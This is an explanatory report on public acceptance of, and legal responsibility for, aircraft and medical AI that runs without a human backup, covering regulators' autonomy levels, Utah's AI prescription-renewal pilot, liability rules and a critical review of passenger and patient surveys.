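# Aircraft and medical AI without a human backup: public acceptance and legal responsibility

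## What does it mean to fly or treat patients without a human backup?

Aircraft and medical software now do much of the work that pilots and physicians used to do. An airliner's autopilot flies most of a typical route and, at airports with the right equipment, can land the aircraft in fog. Medical software reads scans, suggests doses and, in the US state of Utah, handles requests to renew prescriptions. In most places a pilot or physician must still supervise the machine and take responsibility for what goes wrong. Some companies want to use fewer pilots and physicians, or none. Acceptance by passengers and patients, and legal responsibility, would depend a good deal on what "no human" means, since companies, journalists and regulators use such phrases for quite different arrangements.

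### Three tests of a human backup

A human backup is a pilot or clinician who is qualified for the task and can notice a machine's error and take over in time. They must be aware of what is happening with the particular flight or patient, not just the fleet or clinic in general. They also need working controls, the authority to use them, and enough time to act before the harm sets in, which may be seconds, hours or days.

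Someone who fails one of these tests can still look like a safeguard on paper. A flight attendant in an empty cockpit can reach the controls but does not know how to use them. A physician who approves two hundred results in a batch, without opening them, has the licence and the authority but does not know what is in them. A pilot asleep in the crew bunk has to wake up, walk forward and work out what has happened before taking over.

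The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, takes much the same view. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that a workable role includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. Training concerns whether the person is qualified, alerting whether they are aware, and override and recovery whether they have the means to take over. Responsibility is separate from all three, because the person legally responsible for a flight may not be the person who could have saved it.

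How quickly a human backup must act depends on the error. A physician who reviews yesterday's prescription renewals this morning can probably still stop a patient from taking the wrong dose for a month. Someone on the ground has far less time to respond if an aircraft loses lift fifty metres above a roof. The same person may be able to catch slow errors but not fast ones, so knowing that a system "has a human" helps little without knowing which errors that person could catch.

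### From full human control to none

Between a full crew and an empty control room lie several arrangements, and medicine has its own series.

| Sector | Step | What the human does | Is there a human backup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Two pilots | One flies or manages the autopilot while the other monitors | Yes, and each pilot also backs up the other |
| Aviation | One pilot | Flies alone, for part of the cruise or for the whole flight | Yes, as long as that pilot stays awake and well |
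| Aviation | Remote pilot | Flies one aircraft from the ground over a data link | Yes, as long as the link holds |
| Aviation | Remote supervisor of several aircraft | Watches them and gives commands, but does not fly by hand | For some errors |
| Aviation | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| Medicine | Assistive AI | Reviews each output before it affects the patient | Yes, if the review is a real one |
| Medicine | Review after the fact | Checks decisions, or a sample of them, once they have taken effect | Only against slow harm |
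| Medicine | Escalation of doubtful cases only | Decides the cases that the machine hands over | For those cases only |
| Medicine | No clinician | Nothing | No |

"One pilot" can refer to two proposals. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), an airline puts two pilots on board, and one rests during the cruise while the other is alone at the controls. In single-pilot operations, there is only one pilot on board. If the pilot at the controls collapses, an eMCO flight still has a second pilot to wake, but a single-pilot flight has only its automation and any help from the ground.

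In a fully autonomous operation, the machine completes the flight or the clinical decision with no human backup for that flight or patient. The last step in each sector qualifies. A flight under a remote supervisor may also qualify if the supervisor has too many aircraft to watch or cannot act quickly enough. Medical AI is usually considered autonomous if its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case first, which includes every step in the table after assistive AI.

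Escalation may be less safe than it sounds, because the software determines which cases a clinician sees. The clinician can protect patients whose cases the software flags as doubtful, but no one reviews a case that the software gets wrong with high confidence.

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA sorted AI systems by how much authority the machine has, regardless of crew size. At level 1, the software assists and the human decides and acts. At level 2, the software can choose and carry out actions, but the human can override it at any time and stays accountable. At level 3, the software has full authority, either with a human monitoring remotely (3A) or with no human involved (3B). EASA considered that accountability would stay as it is today at levels 1 and 2 but would need to be reconsidered at level 3. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft for comment that extends the technical guidance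 to level 3. In September, EASA's conference paper still listed who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question regulators should ask applicants.

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the procedure codes that US physicians use for billing, and its *CPT Appendix S* classifies software for those codes. In the wording its panel accepted in May 2026, "assistive" software supplies data for a physician to interpret, "augmentative" software produces something like a risk score, and "autonomous" software reaches a conclusion by itself. The autonomous class has three levels. At level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician accepts or rejects it. At level II, the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, such as by raising an alert. At level III, the software starts treatment on its own and continues unless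 a physician steps in. The AMA still expects a physician to review how level III software performs, typically over many interventions.

A product can be "autonomous" in the AMA's sense even if a physician approves every recommendation it makes. By the three tests, that product is assistive AI with a human backup. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel revised its definitions partly because physicians needed clearer guidance on when they must interpret an output and when it can stand alone. If physicians found this distinction unclear, patients are unlikely to recognize it from a news story.

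### "Autonomous" in the headlines

In July 2026, Daleo's *NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* described an air taxi from Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, that carries four passengers and has no cockpit. Wisk and the US space agency NASA had tested how many such aircraft one person on the ground could supervise. Brinkmann reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that, over four days of simulation, Wisk's supervisors watched flights between two California airfields about 65 kilometres apart, while NASA provided the air traffic controllers. Some runs included emergencies, such as a missed approach followed by a landing elsewhere, and at times one supervisor faced more than one at once.

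Wisk concluded that one person can safely manage three aircraft. That may be right, but the company would not say how many flights it had simulated. The margin is also small, since NASA had reported in January that more than four aircraft could overwhelm one person. Tellingly, Wisk's own programme manager called the supervisor a "pilot" when describing the tests to Brinkmann.

Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works* describes a supervisor who coordinates with air traffic control, starts the flight and monitors it to the end. If the data link drops, the supervisor can no longer take over, and software on board lands the aircraft. A flight can therefore start with a human backup and lose it in mid-air.

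The medical case comes from Utah, which announced on 6 January 2026 that it would evaluate "autonomous AI" for prescription renewals (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The company Doctronic runs the service in a regulatory sandbox, in which a government relaxes some rules for a supervised trial. Six months later, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor".

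Yet the headlines describe the aim of the trial better than its early months. About three months after the launch, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot was still in the first of three phases, in which a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. The software could handle only renewals of medicines that a clinician had already prescribed, and no controlled drugs. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that Doctronic planned to have physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs before full automation. When the Axios reporter tried the service, the software refused the renewal and escalated the case to a doctor by video, so a human was involved even though the software had made the first decision.

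### Who must be present, who may be punished and who pays

A duty under a regulation or a licence applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. For example, a pilot who flies without a valid medical certificate breaches a duty even if the flight lands safely. In aviation, the central duty falls on the pilot in command, who has final responsibility under the rules for a flight's operation and safety.

Negligence, by contrast, requires that someone was harmed. The injured person has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm, as when a mechanic leaves a panel loose and it falls off and injures a passenger. Courts judge professionals against the standard of care, meaning the care that a reasonably competent professional would give in the same circumstances. A physician who orders the test that competent colleagues would have ordered meets that standard,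 even if the test misses the tumour. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, as when a physician prescribes penicillin without reading the record of the patient's allergy and the patient goes into shock.

Other rules can make someone other than the professional liable. Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product. If faulty autopilot software puts a plane into a dive, injured passengers can claim against the autopilot's maker. Product liability is often strict, which means that the injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness. Strict liability also applies to the keeper of a tiger, who must pay for a mauling however good the fence was. An employer is also liable for wrongs that its staff commit at work, so a hospital must pay if one of its nurses carelessly gives a patient ten times the right dose.

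Malpractice and employer liability both start from something a person did, so they fit badly when no person made the decision. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, writes that most legal experts still hold the clinician responsible when AI only assists, but sees an "accountability gap" with fully autonomous systems. A patient cannot sue a machine and has to look for a defendant among those who built, installed or maintained it. A hospital is liable for its nurses as employees, so that liability extends to its software only by analogy.

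Who must be present, who may be punished and who pays compensation are separate questions. Suppose the rules require a supervisor on the ground for an air taxi. The supervisor leaves the desk for coffee, and a software defect that nobody on the ground could have corrected causes a hard landing that injures the passengers. The regulator may suspend the supervisor's licence for leaving the desk, but the supervisor probably owes the passengers nothing, because the absence did not cause their injuries. The manufacturer may owe them substantial compensation, even though no rule required it to have anyone there.

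Utah's trial also treats these questions separately. It relaxed the rules on who must be present and who may be punished, but left the rules on compensation alone. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived those requirements. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division withholds its usual penalties, but may impose them if Doctronic breaks the terms and cannot fix the breach. Injured patients keep every legal remedy they had against the company. Doctronic also agreed to cover claims against the two state agencies arising from its work.

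### Whose acceptance, and of what

Surveys measure stated willingness, or what people say they would do, which can differ from what they do when there is a ticket to buy or a prescription to collect. Someone who tells a researcher that they would never board an aircraft without a pilot might board one if the ticket were half the price and their neighbours had been flying that way for a year. Others who say they are willing might change their minds at the gate. No airline sells seats on a pilotless airliner, so these answers cannot be checked against behaviour.

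People's behaviour can also be misleading evidence of whether they accept AI without a human backup. When patients renewed prescriptions through Doctronic's AI in its first phase, a licensed practitioner also authorised each request, so using the service did not show that they were willing to go without one. Not every patient would know whether a practitioner was involved, either. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce requires it to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain, but the listed disclosures do not include whether a physician will check the request.

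Professionals may also judge a system differently from the people who use it. Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Utah service while patients were using it (Cabrera, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter requesting this (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In aviation, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, holds that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority" (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*).

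Pilots and physicians know of failures that passengers and patients never see. They also have jobs and professional standing at stake, so their objections reflect both expertise and self-interest, and surveys of the public cannot substitute for asking them. Their consent matters in practice because, at every step before the last in each sector, someone qualified still has to watch the aircraft, take the escalated cases and review the results. A service that patients like may stall if no physician will do this work.

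## Would people board an aircraft with no pilot?

Most people say no when asked whether they would board a pilotless aircraft, but many change their answer when told to assume that the aircraft has proved safe. The newest study, *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), found both reactions in the same passengers. Researchers at Kingston University London surveyed 312 passengers and found that 23% would "definitely" or "probably" board a pilotless aircraft, while 61% were unlikely or very unlikely to. Of the 15 pilots they also questioned, 12 (80%) opposed removing human pilots entirely.

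The passengers then answered again, supposing that pilotless aircraft had a better safety record than aircraft with human pilots. 47% said they were likely to fly on one and 31% highly likely, which raised the willing share from 23% to 78%. But this condition assumes the safety that passengers doubt. In the same survey, 68% had low or very low confidence in automation that handles every phase of a flight, and no pilotless airliner has a safety record yet. The 78% is therefore better evidence of what people object to than of how many would buy a ticket.

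The researchers recruited passengers online and through social media, taking whoever was easy to reach. About 93% were between 18 and 34, two-thirds were men, and most lived in the UK. In other surveys, young people and men are more willing to fly without a pilot, so a sample that matched the flying public would probably have given a figure below 23%. The paper also gives two figures for the share of passengers who worry about cybersecurity, 64% in the summary and 62% in the results, which is a reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

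### Surveys since 2003

Vance, Bird and Tiffin (2019), in *Autonomous Airliners Anytime Soon?*, trace surveys on this question back to 2003, when MacSween-George asked 200 people whether they would fly in an "automated (unmanned) aircraft". About 11% said yes.

Vance ran a larger survey in October 2013, with 1,506 usable responses. It asked people to rate, from 0 to 100%, how likely they were to travel on an unmanned, autonomous airliner "in the foreseeable future". The average was 31%. They then read a short story about a future in which such airliners exist, and answered again. According to *Research*, on the aviation news site AVweb, 44% put their chance of flying above 50%. That figure comes from their second answers.

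The investment bank UBS surveyed 7,940 people in the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Australia in 2017. Vance and colleagues report that 17% were very or somewhat likely to take a pilotless flight and 54% were very or somewhat unlikely to. Nusca (2017), in *1 in 2 People Say They Won't Fly In a Fully Automated Aircraft*, wrote that 54% "refuse to board a remote-controlled plane", but the survey asked about pilotless flights, and the 54% included people who were only somewhat unlikely to take one.

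A year later the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,109 US adults for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union. In *Few Would be Comfortable with Flying on Pilotless Airliners* (2018), Ipsos reported that 15% would be comfortable as a passenger on a "completely pilotless" aircraft and 81% would not.

The most favourable large survey came from Ansys, which sells engineering simulation software. It polled 22,041 adults online in 11 markets, including China and India, in April and May 2019. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) reports that 70% would be willing to fly in an autonomous aircraft during their lifetime, and 58% within the next decade.

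| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, 2013 | 1,506 people, 72% of them in aviation, maths or science | Likelihood of flying, after a story about the future | 44% above one half | University research |
| UBS, 2017 | 7,940 people in five Western countries | Likelihood of taking a pilotless flight | 17% likely, 54% unlikely | Investment bank |
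| Vance and colleagues, 2018 | 1,021 US users of an online task marketplace | Likelihood of flying in the foreseeable future | 53% above one half | University research |
| Ipsos, 2018 | 1,109 US adults | Comfort on a completely pilotless aircraft | 15% comfortable, 81% not | Pilots' union |
| Ansys, 2019 | 22,041 adults in 11 markets | Willingness within a decade, or a lifetime | 58%, or 70% | Software company |
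| Kingston University, 2025 | 312 passengers, 93% of them aged 18 to 34 | Whether they would board | 23% willing, 61% unlikely | No external funding |

### Why the figures are so far apart

Two of these surveys polled Americans about seven weeks apart in 2018. At the end of May, Vance and colleagues repeated the 2013 question with 1,021 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Before reading any story, 53% put their chance of flying on an autonomous airliner above 50%. In late July, Ipsos found that only 15% of Americans would be comfortable on one. Opinion can hardly have changed that much in seven weeks, so most of the gap must come from how the two teams asked their questions and counted the answers.

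The samples differed. Nearly two-thirds of the Mechanical Turk respondents were 35 or younger, whereas Ipsos weighted its sample to match the US adult population. The counting rule probably mattered at least as much. Vance and colleagues counted anyone who ticked a box above 50% as willing to fly, although the question gave 90 to 100% as its example of someone who "would travel". Only about 6% ticked that top box, while 19% ticked the bottom one. A report could therefore use the same answers to say that half of Americans would fly without a pilot or that very few are sure they would.

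This also weakens the claim that the public is warming to the idea. Vance and colleagues fitted a rising curve through surveys from 2003 to 2018, but those surveys used different questions and quite different samples. They concede that differences between their own samples make comparison less accurate. A narrower comparison suggests less movement. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, Ipsos found 65% uncomfortable in 2018. In the Kingston survey, where nearly everyone was in that age range, 61% were unlikely to board. This is weak evidence because the countries and questions also differ, but I would not call it a sign of rapid change.

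The share of people willing to fly was 12 points higher when Ansys asked about their lifetime instead of the next decade. People asked about their lifetime may picture an aircraft that has already flown safely for 20 years, which is close to the condition that changed the Kingston passengers' answers.

Price has a smaller effect. Ipsos asked people to choose between an airline with pilots and a cheaper one without. At 10% off, 77% would refuse the pilotless airline, compared with 71% at 20% off and 66% at 30% off. In the UBS survey, half would not buy a pilotless ticket at any discount. According to Nusca, UBS estimated that US fares might fall by about a tenth, so the small discounts are the realistic ones. Still, a third of the Ipsos sample did not refuse at 30% off, more than twice the share who would be comfortable flying without a pilot. Some people would evidently fly without being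 comfortable, so questions about comfort probably understate how many would board.

The word "pilotless" also leaves open whether someone on the ground can fly the aircraft, but mentioning a remote pilot does not seem to raise support much. In Tam's 2011 survey of aircraft traders and Purdue University faculty, summarised by Vance and colleagues, about 13% supported an airliner that was fully automated or controlled from the ground. Support rose to about 78% when the automated airliner had a backup pilot on board. The respondents were mostly older, experienced flyers, not a cross-section of the public, but the gap is very large.

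A pilots' union paid for the survey with the lowest share of favourable answers, and a company that sells simulation software paid for the one with the highest, so both results suited the sponsor. Some of the wording in the union's survey was loaded. Ipsos asked about spending public money on technology to "eliminate one or both pilots from the cockpit to save airlines money", and 8% made it a priority. But sponsorship cannot explain the low figures by itself. UBS's 17% is close to the union's 15%, although UBS had no pilots' jobs to protect and was interested in savings that it put at $35 billion a year.

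### One pilot, or pilots on the ground

Airlines are more likely to remove one pilot than both, and here too the polling comes largely from unions. The Australian and International Pilots Association (AIPA) commissioned the Redbridge Group to poll 1,022 Australian adults. AIPA (2023) reported that 89% would feel less safe with one pilot at the controls instead of two or more, including 65% who would feel much less safe. It also reported that 83% would be more hesitant to book, and that 88% wanted the government to require two pilots on the flight deck at all times. Only 21% had heard of the push for smaller crews, so most were responding to an idea that was new to them.

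People who are hesitant may still book, so asking whether they would fly comes closer to measuring what they would do. In AVweb's *Last Week's Poll Results*, more than 70% of respondents would not fly on an airliner with only one pilot in the cockpit, but they were readers of an aviation site who chose to take part. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* claims that passengers will not fly with one pilot however cheap the ticket. That is hard to reconcile with the union's own 2018 poll, in which a third of respondents did not refuse to fly on an aircraft with no pilots when the fare was 30% lower.

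There is less academic work on single-pilot airliners. For *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, Stewart and Harris (2019) held four focus groups, in which distrust of the technology came up, and used the discussions to design an online survey.

Experiments can isolate the effect of the crew by asking everyone the same question and changing only the crew. In *Indian and American Consumer Perceptions of Cockpit Configuration Policy* (2015), Indian and American participants read about an aircraft with two pilots in the cockpit, one in the cockpit and one on the ground, or both on the ground. They strongly opposed putting both pilots on the ground, but most accepted it for cargo. MacSween-George found a similar split in 2003, when about half of 200 respondents supported unmanned cargo flights and about a tenth would fly on an unmanned aircraft themselves.

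In its review of earlier experiments, *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility* (2023) reports that people were least willing to fly when nobody was in the cockpit, and preferred a human pilot even when the automated flight was cheaper. One of these experiments described five roles for the pilot, from flying the aircraft on board to managing several automated aircraft at once. The pilot's role affected people's willingness to fly partly through their trust in the automation and in the pilot, but not consistently.

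In another experiment in that review, a supervising pilot on board an autonomous passenger drone made a difference to participants, but in a separate one a flight attendant did not. If these results hold up, passengers want someone who could take over, and company alone is not enough.

### Air taxis

Unlike an airliner, an air taxi is small, electric and unfamiliar, and any of these might put people off even if it had a pilot. In *Consumer Willingness to Fly on Advanced Air Mobility (AAM)*, Ison (2024) surveyed 975 people in the United States about electric air taxis in general, without focusing on the absence of a pilot. Most were interested in flying on one but planned to wait until a few months after the service started.

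People react less favorably when the description leaves out the pilot. After reading an explanation of passenger drones, 54% of US adults told YouGov they would feel unsafe riding in one, and one in 20 said they would feel safe. The two surveys differ in other ways, but they suggest the missing pilot troubles people more than the new kind of aircraft does. In the YouGov poll, 79% also said being able to take control was essential before they would consider boarding, although an untrained passenger would not be a human backup.

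In *Evaluating and Enhancing User Trust in Urban Air Mobility Autonomous Passenger Systems*, Johnson (2025) reports a survey of 407 Americans in which the people slowest to take up air taxis wanted a pilot on board before they would consider riding. Johnson then put 40 people through two simulated flights, the second with one of four cabin displays: flight information, a remote operator's voice, or video of a remote operator in either professional or casual dress. Those who saw the professionally dressed operator reported significantly higher trust in the aircraft. The test was small, with 40 people spread over four displays, and it measured trust during a simulation rather than willingness to board a real aircraft.

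### Differences by country, age and sex

Age makes the clearest difference. In the Ansys survey, more than 80% of people aged 18 to 24 were willing to fly in an autonomous aircraft, compared with 45% of those aged 65 or over. Ipsos found 92% of Americans aged 55 and over uncomfortable, compared with 65% of those under 35. Ison found only a weak link with age, but that survey was not about pilotless flight. According to IBTimes UK, UBS hoped that young respondents would keep their attitude as they grew older. A single survey cannot test that, because the age gap could reflect either a lasting difference between generations or a change in attitude as people age.

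Ipsos found 88% of women and 75% of men uncomfortable with a pilotless airliner. Women were also warier than men in YouGov's poll on passenger drones and Ison's survey on air taxis.

Among the countries UBS surveyed, Americans were the most willing, at 27%, and the French and Germans the least, at 13%. Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues (2018), however, found Americans less willing than Indians when they varied the conditions of an imagined autonomous flight in *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*. Indian participants were generally positive except in the most extreme conditions, while Americans were generally negative except in perfect ones. The choice of countries may therefore partly explain the gap between the UBS and Ansys results, since UBS polled only Western countries and Ansys included India and China.

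### What pilots think

Knowing more about aviation does not seem to make people more willing to fly without a crew. In Vance's 2013 survey, 36% of the 355 respondents who were AVweb readers put their chance of flying above 50%, compared with 44% of the whole sample.

Fourteen of the 15 Kingston pilots agreed that automation had made flying safer, but only one thought a pilotless aircraft could match human decisions in an emergency. One wrote that taking the pilot out "removes the conscience of the flight". When asked what would make pilotless operations acceptable, 12 wanted proof that the aircraft could survive failures safely, 10 wanted regulators worldwide to approve it, and nine wanted open safety data from trials. About 70% saw a long-term threat to pilots' jobs, although 40% expected new work such as supervising flights remotely. The 15 were volunteers from professional networks, and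 two were military pilots, so they cannot represent the whole profession.

The unions are firmer, and oppose even leaving one pilot alone at the controls. ALPA (2025) objects to this for any part of a flight, citing EASA's finding that nobody could sufficiently show such "extended minimum crew operations" to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The International Transport Workers' Federation has since joined ALPA's campaign, bringing in cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and air traffic controllers (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

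## Would patients accept a diagnosis or treatment with no doctor?

Few patients would choose a diagnosis from AI alone or from a doctor working without AI. The largest study of the question, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) by Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The researchers asked patients to suppose that an AI was about as accurate as doctors, and then to choose who should make a diagnosis. Of the 12,652 who answered, 72.9% wanted physicians and AI to work together, with the physician making the final decision. Another 13.6% wanted the two to have equal authority, and 2.5% wanted both involved but AI to decide. Only 4.4% chose AI alone, and 6.6% chose physicians alone.

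The figure for AI alone is low partly because patients could choose both AI and a doctor. If the two are equally accurate, choosing both provides a second opinion at no extra cost. On another question in the same survey, 42.9% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, while 29.9% disagreed. Some of these patients may prefer to have a doctor but accept AI alone if no doctor is available. But the question did not say that no doctor would be involved, so probably fewer than 42.9% would accept fully autonomous care.

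Among patients in very good health, 50.4% would trust AI with a vital decision, compared with 26.0% of those in very poor health. The second group had only 196 people, but the gap is large. People in poor health face such decisions more often, so a poll of mostly healthy adults may overstate acceptance among those who most need treatment.

### What a convenience sample can show

Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires and displayed them in places such as waiting rooms. About half came from radiology departments. The study therefore used a convenience sample, made up of whoever was there and chose to fill in the form, rather than a random one. A large convenience sample can be as skewed as a small one. If patients who dislike technology are less likely to fill in the form, handing out more forms will not correct the skew. The 4.4% is therefore not an estimate for patients worldwide, and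 it has no meaningful margin of error. Answers also varied so much between hospitals that Busch and colleagues ruled out meaningful comparisons between countries.

The sample can still show that one preference is much more common than another, unless the skew is enormous. If patients who wanted AI alone were half as likely as everyone else to fill in the form, their true share would be about 8%. If they were a fifth as likely, it would be about 19%, still a small minority.

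Smaller studies have had similar results. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of people with cancer, nine of which covered whether patients preferred AI, a physician or both. Most patients preferred a physician who uses AI as a tool. In one of the studies, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over screening by a physician or AI alone. Some patients would trust AI by itself, particularly if it was more accurate.

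A more serious weakness of the 43-country data is its age. Busch and colleagues surveyed patients between February and November 2023, when chatbots were new to most people, and 72% of the patients reported little or no knowledge of AI. Many more people have used AI since then.

### Most polls ask about AI that helps a doctor

Most newer polls use random samples of US adults, but few include questions about care without a doctor. In January 2026, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of 1,007 adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Ravi Tripathi, the center's chief health informatics officer, attributed the drop to the usual hype cycle of a new technology and expected openness to recover within two to five years. "Part of their care" could mean anything from taking notes to choosing a treatment, so the drop is good evidence that Americans have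 become less open to medical AI in general but weak evidence about whether they would accept treatment with no doctor.

In an April 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 49% of adults were not comfortable with providers using AI tools rather than their experience alone, while 36% were at least somewhat comfortable. The survey asked about AI that assists doctors, who would still use their own experience. Yet Shryock (2026), in *Patients trust AI almost as much as their doctors*, described the 49% as uncomfortable with a doctor using AI "instead of independent clinical judgment", which is a more alarming prospect. The article's headline also goes beyond its evidence, a consultancy's survey in which 89% of Americans who use AI for health information found it helpful, and 96% found their primary care physician helpful. People can find information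 helpful without wanting its source to make their medical decisions.

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reported that they were generally open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, but wanted a human to review its work. About 47% expected AI to make relationships between patients and doctors worse, and 10% expected it to make them better. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. This scenario also includes a provider, though "relied on" suggests one who mostly follows the AI.

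Other polls find as much unease about AI that assists doctors. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reported that only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI. In a survey for the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), 51% said AI makes them trust healthcare less and 12% said more.

Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reported on a Gallup poll that found patients more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assume. But the patients' comfort depended on human oversight, a condition Thompson (2026) also described in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*. Clinics that hold back assistive AI for fear of upsetting patients may be misjudging them, but the poll does not support removing the clinician.

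### Diagnosis, prescriptions, surgery and mental health

For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), Ipsos asked 254 US patients how comfortable they were with AI doing various tasks "completely on its own". Wolters Kluwer sells information and software to hospitals.

| Task for AI on its own | All patients comfortable | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments | 79% | 84% | 74% |
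| Renewing or prescribing medication | 69% | 76% | 62% |
| Interpreting X-rays and other images | 59% | 71% | 47% |
| Prescribing after a new diagnosis | 52% | 63% | 41% |
| Analysing test results and ordering treatment | 52% | 62% | 42% |
| Making a diagnosis and recommending treatment | 48% | 61% | 36% |

These figures are probably higher than they would be among the general public. The patients came from online panels, and more than seven in ten used AI several times a week. At about the same time, the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that only 39% of US adults used it that often. In addition, 89% of the same patients thought it important for human experts to validate the sources behind AI-generated content, which seems inconsistent with their other answers. Some may have assumed that the AI would do the task alone but a doctor would look at the result afterwards.

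How the tasks rank is more informative than the level of support for each. Support was 17 points higher for "renewing or prescribing" than for prescribing after a new diagnosis. The first item combines renewals with prescribing, but the gap suggests that people would sooner let a machine continue a doctor's decision than make a new one. Utah made the same distinction when it limited Doctronic's AI to renewals.

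Surgery attracts the least support. EMARKETER's *Consumer trust in AI healthcare slips as familiarity proves key* cites a Sacred Heart University poll in which 12.7% of respondents would be comfortable with AI for surgical procedures, compared with 24.7% for diagnosis and 39.6% for scheduling. It is unclear from that wording whether a surgeon would be in the room. The diagnosis figure is about half of Wolters Kluwer's, a gap similar to those between the airliner polls.

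Acceptance also seems to depend on how serious the illness is. In the 43-country study, 34.0% accepted AI even for severe diseases, 27.9% only for minor illnesses such as a cold, and 11.4% for nothing. The question did not distinguish between AI helping a doctor and AI replacing one. Busch and colleagues cite an earlier US survey by Khullar and colleagues that focused on AI replacing physicians. In that survey, 55% accepted it for diagnoses from chest X-rays but only 31% for diagnosing cancer.

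The polls on mental health cover information and support rather than treatment by a machine. Health Populi (2026), summarising KFF's poll, reports that a third of adults trust AI to give reliable information on physical health and 23% on mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on Pew's June survey, in which 36% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, 17% thought they do more to help, and about three in ten were unsure.

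Young adults were no more hopeful on balance. Among those under 30, 41% thought chatbots do more harm than good for depression, and 23% thought the reverse. Yet KFF found that people aged 18 to 29 were the most likely to have asked AI about their mental health in the past year, at 28%, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over.

### How many people already leave the doctor out

About a quarter to a third of US adults have asked AI about their health. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, put the share at 25% in late 2025, KFF found 32% in early 2026, and Kikuchi and colleagues found 34% in June. Most use it alongside a doctor, but some use it instead of one. Estimates of how many depend heavily on which group the percentage describes. For instance, the Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 55% of chatbot users, or 28% of all adults, turn to chatbots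 to get health information quickly.

According to an Ohio State press release, 51% of the adults surveyed had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. That is hard to believe if only about a third of adults use AI for health at all. The release also says 62% use AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, whereas KFF found that 16% of adults had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor. Both Ohio State figures make more sense as shares of people who already use AI for health, though neither the release nor the summary by SSRS, the firm that ran the poll, makes this clear. If so, the 51% would be about 17% of all adults.

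The estimate that 14 million Americans skipped a provider is inconsistent with West Health's other figures. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) reports a survey of 5,660 adults by Gallup and the nonprofit group West Health. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% did not see a provider they otherwise would have seen, because of what the AI told them. West Health projects this to roughly 14 million adults, which would require 100 million recent users. But by its own count, only about 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. Neither West Health nor Gallup explains the difference, so 9 million is a safer upper limit.

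| Poll | What people reported | Whom the percentage covers | Rough share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | 51% made an important health decision using AI without a professional | Probably people who use AI for health | 17% |
| KFF | 42% did not follow up with a doctor about physical health | People who asked AI about it in the past year | 12% |
| KFF | 58% did not follow up with a professional about mental health | People who asked AI about it in the past year | 9% |
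| West Health | 14% skipped a visit because of AI's advice | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Under 4% |

KFF's figures include people who would never have seen a doctor about the problem. West Health counted only visits that people would otherwise have made, and only over 30 days, so its share for a whole year would be higher. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, AI-generated information had led 10% of patients to delay or avoid care, but 26% to seek it sooner.

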